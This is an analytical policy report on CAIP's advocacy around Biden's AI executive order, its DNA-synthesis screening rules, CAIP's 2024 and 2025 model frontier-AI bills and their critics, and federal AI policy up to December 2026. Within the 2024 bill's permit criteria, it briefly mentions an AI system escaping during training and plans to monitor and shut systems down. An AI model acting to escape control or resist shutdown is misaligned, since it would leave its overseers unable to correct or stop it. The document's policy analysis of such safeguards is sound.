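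Agencies were generally quick to do what the order told them. In October 2024, the Biden administration reported that they had completed every action due in the first year on schedule, more than a hundred of them. This was somewhat overstated, because NIST's guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models were still a draft. Green-Lowe's criticism that new responsibilities for AI developers were "largely missing" is stronger than a general charge of slowness, because agencies could meet every deadline for reports and guidance without creating any such responsibilities.

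### Why Green-Lowe admired the DNA provisions

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious customer could order part of a dangerous virus. Section 4.4(b) gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen orders and customers. OSTP had to set criteria for identifying dangerous sequences, methods for checking customers, and ways to report suspicious activity to the authorities.

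Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to make it a condition of funding that researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the screening framework. Homeland Security would develop a way to stress-test the suppliers' screening and report on the results each year.

Green-Lowe thought the danger from unregulated DNA sales had been limited because most terrorists did not know enough biology to order a dangerous sequence. He believed AI would eventually give them that expertise, so the government had to cut off access to the material. He expected the funding condition to work because so much of the biotech sector depends on federal money that few major companies would risk losing it.

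The condition would have worked indirectly, by giving suppliers a reason to adopt screening. A terrorist is unlikely to have a federal grant, so a rule for grant holders does little to stop him from placing an order, but a supplier that screens everyone would also check his order. A supplier with no grant-funded customers could have carried on as before.

Green-Lowe described the penalty as more certain than it was. He said any lab that ignored the standards would lose access to all life-sciences funding, but the order told agencies to impose the condition "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" and did not specify what a lab would lose by breaking it. The reference to applicable law is routine, but "as appropriate" let agencies decide where the condition should apply. Agencies could also accept a supplier's own statement that it followed the framework. He had criticized the order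 elsewhere for leaving this kind of discretion.

OSTP published the framework on 29 April 2024, and the purchasing condition was due to apply from late April 2025. Trump's revocation of the AI order did not automatically cancel the framework. AILA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a follow-up order that told officials to look for actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. On 5 May 2025, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, kept the idea of a funding condition and called for enforcement instead of voluntary statements by suppliers. Both administrations accepted the approach that Green-Lowe admired, but there was almost no time to see whether the 2024 version worked.

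### Could a funding condition work for AI?

Green-Lowe asked the administration to develop a "similarly effective approach" to the other risks of advanced AI, but he did not say what money it could withhold. The largest AI developers are funded by private investment and sales, not research grants. Section 5.2 of the order set up a pilot program to give researchers access to computing power and data. The government could have attached safety conditions to this program, but they would have bound university researchers much more than the companies training the most powerful models.

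Government contracts offer more leverage, and CAIP supported using them to encourage AI testing. But a developer that found the conditions too costly could give up its federal customers and keep the rest of its business, whereas a biology lab that depends on federal grants has no comparable choice.

The cloud rule was a closer match for the DNA provisions because it also relied on suppliers to check their customers. CAIP's proposal for random samples of real cases would have served some of the same purpose as Homeland Security's stress tests for DNA. The government could have penalized violations under its emergency powers, without needing to fund the cloud companies or their customers. However, those powers cover only transactions with a foreign connection, so the rule would not have covered an American developer training a model in its own data center.

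## The case for a statute and CAIP's model bills

A law could bind American AI developers directly, without relying on grants or emergency powers. CAIP argued for such a law throughout 2024 and early 2025, and drafted two complete bills to show Congress what one might contain.

### Why CAIP wanted Congress to act

Green-Lowe wanted a statute mainly because Congress rarely repeals its own laws. In his May 2025 account of CAIP's strategy, he called Congress the only institution that can make lasting decisions and reliably override companies worth billions. He expected voluntary standards to fail because a single holdout could release a dangerous model and because companies break promises. He said OpenAI, for example, had gone back on a promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. He thought state laws would work somewhat better, but that the federal government could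 override them and the companies could outspend the states. He wrote that Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, compared with $20 million for the whole Civil Division of California's Department of Justice.

By 15 May 2024, when Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap for congressional committees to turn into law, CAIP had spent a year complaining that Congress studied AI without legislating. Green-Lowe responded in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) that the roadmap "has no destination", because a year of listening sessions had not produced a draft bill. As an alternative, he offered CAIP's first model bill, which he said would create an office with the staff and authority to collect information about dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene. This understated the office's powers, since it could also have refused companies permission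 to train or release a model.

The Supreme Court gave CAIP another argument on 28 June 2024, when it overruled the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now have to interpret the law themselves. In *Supreme Court’s Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* (Center for AI Policy, 2024), Green-Lowe reasoned that AI changes too quickly for Congress to pass a new law for every change, so Congress has to give a regulator the authority to adjust the rules, and after the ruling it has to do so explicitly.

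The argument applies to Biden's order because the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule depended on the department's reading of the Defense Production Act, and a court would no longer have deferred to that reading. Green-Lowe recommended section 6(g) of CAIP's bill as suitable language. CAIP had published that clause in April, before the ruling, to address the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization before letting an agency decide matters of great economic or political importance. The clause "expressly authorized" a new agency to judge which safety measures were necessary. That wording would help under both doctrines, although a court could still strike down a rule that went beyond the law.

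After Trump won the 2024 election, CAIP defended the order it had criticized. *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) acknowledged that the order could be improved but warned that a "careless or hasty repeal" could make safety testing less consistent and less rigorous. CAIP feared that the AI Safety Institute might stop testing models before release. It also predicted that states would fill the gap with differing laws, which could give companies more rules to follow than a federal law would.

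CAIP's last major complaint before the repeal was again about Congress. *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) summarizes an op-ed that Green-Lowe published in The Hill in the first full week of January. A House task force had just issued a 273-page report on AI that used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. CAIP called the report thoughtful but thought two years of deliberation should have led to decisions. The word count is weak evidence of what the report covered, but the task force also had not drafted a law on catastrophic risks.

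### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about two weeks after the op-ed. The revocation ended the order's instructions to federal agencies, including those behind Commerce's two unfinished rules. Rules that agencies had already completed, such as the new H-1B visa rule, stayed in force.

The AI Safety Institute also survived. In February, Green-Lowe was quoted in Fortune (2025) saying that threatened cuts there would "severely impact" the government's ability to study and address AI safety. The administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By 2026 CAISI was developing ways to evaluate advanced models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, but it had no legal authority to regulate them. The revocation therefore did not end government testing, although CAIP had feared it might.

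### The 2024 bill

CAIP announced its first bill nine months before the revocation, in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Center for AI Policy, 2024). The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would nominate and the Senate confirm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the bill section by section. It sorted AI systems into four tiers:

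- **Low concern:** systems whose final training run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations. Their developers had no special duties.
- **Medium concern:** systems at or above 10²⁴ operations that did not belong in a higher tier. Developers had to register their training plans in advance and test the system every month. If it scored 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, they had to stop training and report it.
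- **High concern:** systems with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or near the frontier. Developers needed permits.
- **Extremely high concern:** a tier that the regulator would define within 12 months. It had 30 months to set conditions for releasing such systems.

The starting threshold was one-hundredth of the order's 10²⁶ operations. A new model the size of Falcon 180B, the Emirati model that Green-Lowe had cited as a warning, would have been large enough for the medium tier.

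A developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. A randomly chosen panel of three officials would decide each application within 60 days, with help from outside technical experts. The panel would consider, among other things, whether the developer could predict the system's abilities, how it would keep the system from escaping during training, and what evidence showed that the system would behave as intended. The developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts. The regulator could also require outside audits or insurance.

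The bill did not specify how well an applicant had to do on these points. It required the regulator to write a scoring system, so the minimum standard that Green-Lowe had found lacking in the order would not have existed until the regulator wrote it. Mowshowitz supported the bill's general approach but worried that a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would win approval. The panel could also consider an applicant's reputation, which he thought might let officials favor some companies.

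A person could go to prison for 10 to 25 years for training a system after being refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying in an application or defying an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit carried a sentence of six months to a year. As thezvi noticed, a developer who never applied for a permit would therefore face a lighter sentence than one who was refused and went ahead anyway. Victims could sue developers even if the developers had not been careless, and could seek punitive damages.

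The president could also declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During an emergency the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier development altogether.

### Chilson's attack and Green-Lowe's reply

Neil Chilson, who had told Congress that Biden's order went too far, thought this bill was far worse. In *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, published in Reason, he called it "shocking in its authoritarianism". He objected that it covered everything from weather forecasting to weapons, and that open-source projects would have to verify the identity of every user. The regulator could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority, and anyone who bought or sold even one covered chip without filing a form would commit a crime.

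Green-Lowe (2024) called the article "deeply misleading" in his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* on 8 July. He said that the bill explicitly exempted weather models, that open-source developers would pay no application fees, and that regulators had to treat open approaches fairly. He also said the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

Green-Lowe was closer to the truth on weather forecasting. The bill named it as a use that should qualify for a fast-track application of less than two pages, which is a light burden but not quite the exemption he described.

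Green-Lowe's answer on open source was weaker, because a project that pays no fee may still have to identify its users. The permit criteria for model weights included knowing customers' real identities, and the deployment criteria included plans to monitor a system and shut it down if necessary. A developer cannot do either once anyone can download the weights. Under the bill, officials had to weigh the benefits of openness and could not refuse such models automatically, but Mowshowitz concluded that an open model in the high-concern tier would fail most of the deployment criteria, which he thought was the right result. Chilson described the effect on open models more accurately than Green-Lowe did, even though the bill did not state it as a flat requirement.

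Chilson also objected to the bill's limits on outside control of the regulator, which Green-Lowe's letter did not defend. The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a chance to reject new regulations. The bill let the regulator skip the act's usual waiting period if delay would create a major security risk, though Congress could still vote the rule down afterwards. If it did, the regulator could issue a similar rule after changing at least one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. Even Mowshowitz wanted that provision removed. Another clause barred courts from setting aside a stricter rule unless the regulator had exceeded its authority or there was "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so posed no major security risk. Chilson overstated the point when he wrote that the bill tried to exempt the regulator from the review act, but it would have made the regulator unusually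 hard to overrule.

### Could a law fix the rules too early?

Green-Lowe counted Congress's reluctance to repeal laws as an advantage, but it would also preserve a bad rule. Critics of AI regulation often argue that nobody yet knows the right requirements and that a statute would be hard to correct. CAIP's change of thresholds gives this worry some support. A little over a year after proposing 10²⁴ operations as the starting point, CAIP published a second bill that exempted developers based on how much they spent on training.

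CAIP's solution was to let the regulator update the technical definitions. This would have worked better for thresholds that had become too high than for those that had become too low. The 2024 bill required a yearly check on whether the high-concern thresholds were adequate, but not on whether they were still necessary. Chilson also pointed to a provision that made rules hard to "weaken or loosen". The bill would have answered the objection better if it had let the regulator relax rules as easily as tighten them.

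Green-Lowe's stronger reply was about timing. He did not expect Congress to pass the bill in any particular year, but he thought a disaster might suddenly create demand for a law, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led to the PATRIOT Act and the 2008 financial crisis to the Dodd-Frank Act. In his view, advocates had wasted such an opportunity in spring 2023 because they had no concrete policy to offer when warnings about AI alarmed Congress. Drafting a bill in advance would at least give people time to find its flaws, and the exchange with Chilson had begun to reveal them.

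### The 2025 bill

CAIP released its second bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025. Green-Lowe described it as a more "Republican-friendly" version that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the bill exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and those who built narrow systems with limited uses.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would need an independent auditor to certify that the model's safeguards were enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. Green-Lowe argued that outside evaluators had little bargaining power under the voluntary system. Companies often gave them an early version of a model and too little time to test it. If a poor audit result could block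 a release, companies would have a reason to cooperate. An auditor who depends on developers for business still has a reason to be lenient, so the plan needed officials who could recognize a weak audit, and the bill gave the Administration special powers to recruit technical staff.

Several changes made the bill narrower. The 2024 version required four kinds of permit, while CAIP's descriptions of the 2025 version mention permits only for deployment. Chilson had complained about paperwork for a single chip, and the 2025 version required reports only from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. Private groups could sue over an AI disaster only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage, although the federal government could sue on the public's behalf. The bill kept emergency powers and provided for compensating innocent parties.

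| | Biden's order | CAIP's 2024 bill | CAIP's 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting** | Training plans, security measures, test results and large clusters | Training plans, monthly test results and AI hardware | Large sales of AI chips; government experts track AI trends |
| **Testing** | No duty to test | Monthly tests for the medium tier; permits can require outside audits | Independent audit before release |
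| **Minimum safeguards** | None for frontier developers | Regulator sets them through permit criteria | Auditor certifies safeguards and regulator reviews them; security standards for data centers |
| **Enforcement** | Penalties in existing statutes | Refusal of permits, lawsuits and prison | Refusal of deployment permits and lawsuits |
| **Durability** | Any president can revoke it | Lasts unless Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down | Lasts unless Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |

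Only a small part of either bill would have written the order into law. The provisions closest to the order were those on monitoring hardware and training, along with the 2025 bill's identity checks on data centers' customers. Congress could have adopted those parts alone, starting with the explicit authority to require reports that the Center for AI Policy had requested in October 2024. Mandatory audits, permits, new grounds for lawsuits and a new regulator went beyond what Biden had ordered, and he could not have created most of them without Congress.

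*Model Legislation* (Center for AI Policy) calls the 2025 bill ambitious by the standards of Congress but "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. CAIP invited congressional offices to take any part they found useful and offered three smaller proposals to those that wanted less. Green-Lowe said CAIP did not campaign for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because congressional staff met the idea with blank stares, though they were willing to discuss mandatory audits.

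### CAIP after spring 2025

CAIP had little time to promote the new bill. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 in cash and needed about $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe said its income had fallen by more than half that year after several funders turned it down. By then CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices had accepted its edits to their own AI bills, but none of those bills passed.

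Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had shut down for lack of funding. CAIP, however, states on its donation page that it ceased most active operations as of June 2025 and laid off most of its staff, but kept a small reserve to review federal bills confidentially and support a network of grassroots advocates. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

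### Federal law in December 2026

The Trump administration changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to LawAI, the order called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive cyber abilities before release. The administration reportedly finished the program's framework in early August but declined to publish it.

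Companies had reason to doubt that they could refuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote that in June the administration had effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. It called this a de facto licensing scheme. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the program was voluntary in name only because the export controls on Anthropic served as a threat to other developers. Officials were thus delaying releases, which Green-Lowe had wanted them to have the power to do. But CAIP's 2024 bill would have given companies written criteria and a right of appeal. Trump's order also has the same weakness as Biden's, since a later president can revoke it.

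In the same week as Trump's order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The draft act would give CAISI a statutory basis and $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029. According to the American Action Forum, it would require transparency and independent verification from frontier developers, but not government approval to release a model.

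A more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the order's old threshold, and counts later substantial modifications toward the total. Licensed private organizations would review the largest developers' safety frameworks, and the government could issue emergency orders. CAIP's 2025 bill also relied on private auditors, but this does not show that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors drew on it.

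Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in 2026 that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This may be too harsh on the FRONTIER Act, whose text, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, has the reviewers assess whether a developer's framework and practices are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". California, New York and Illinois had meanwhile passed their own frontier AI laws, much as CAIP had predicted in 2024.

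Neither federal bill had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse when the new one convenes in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.
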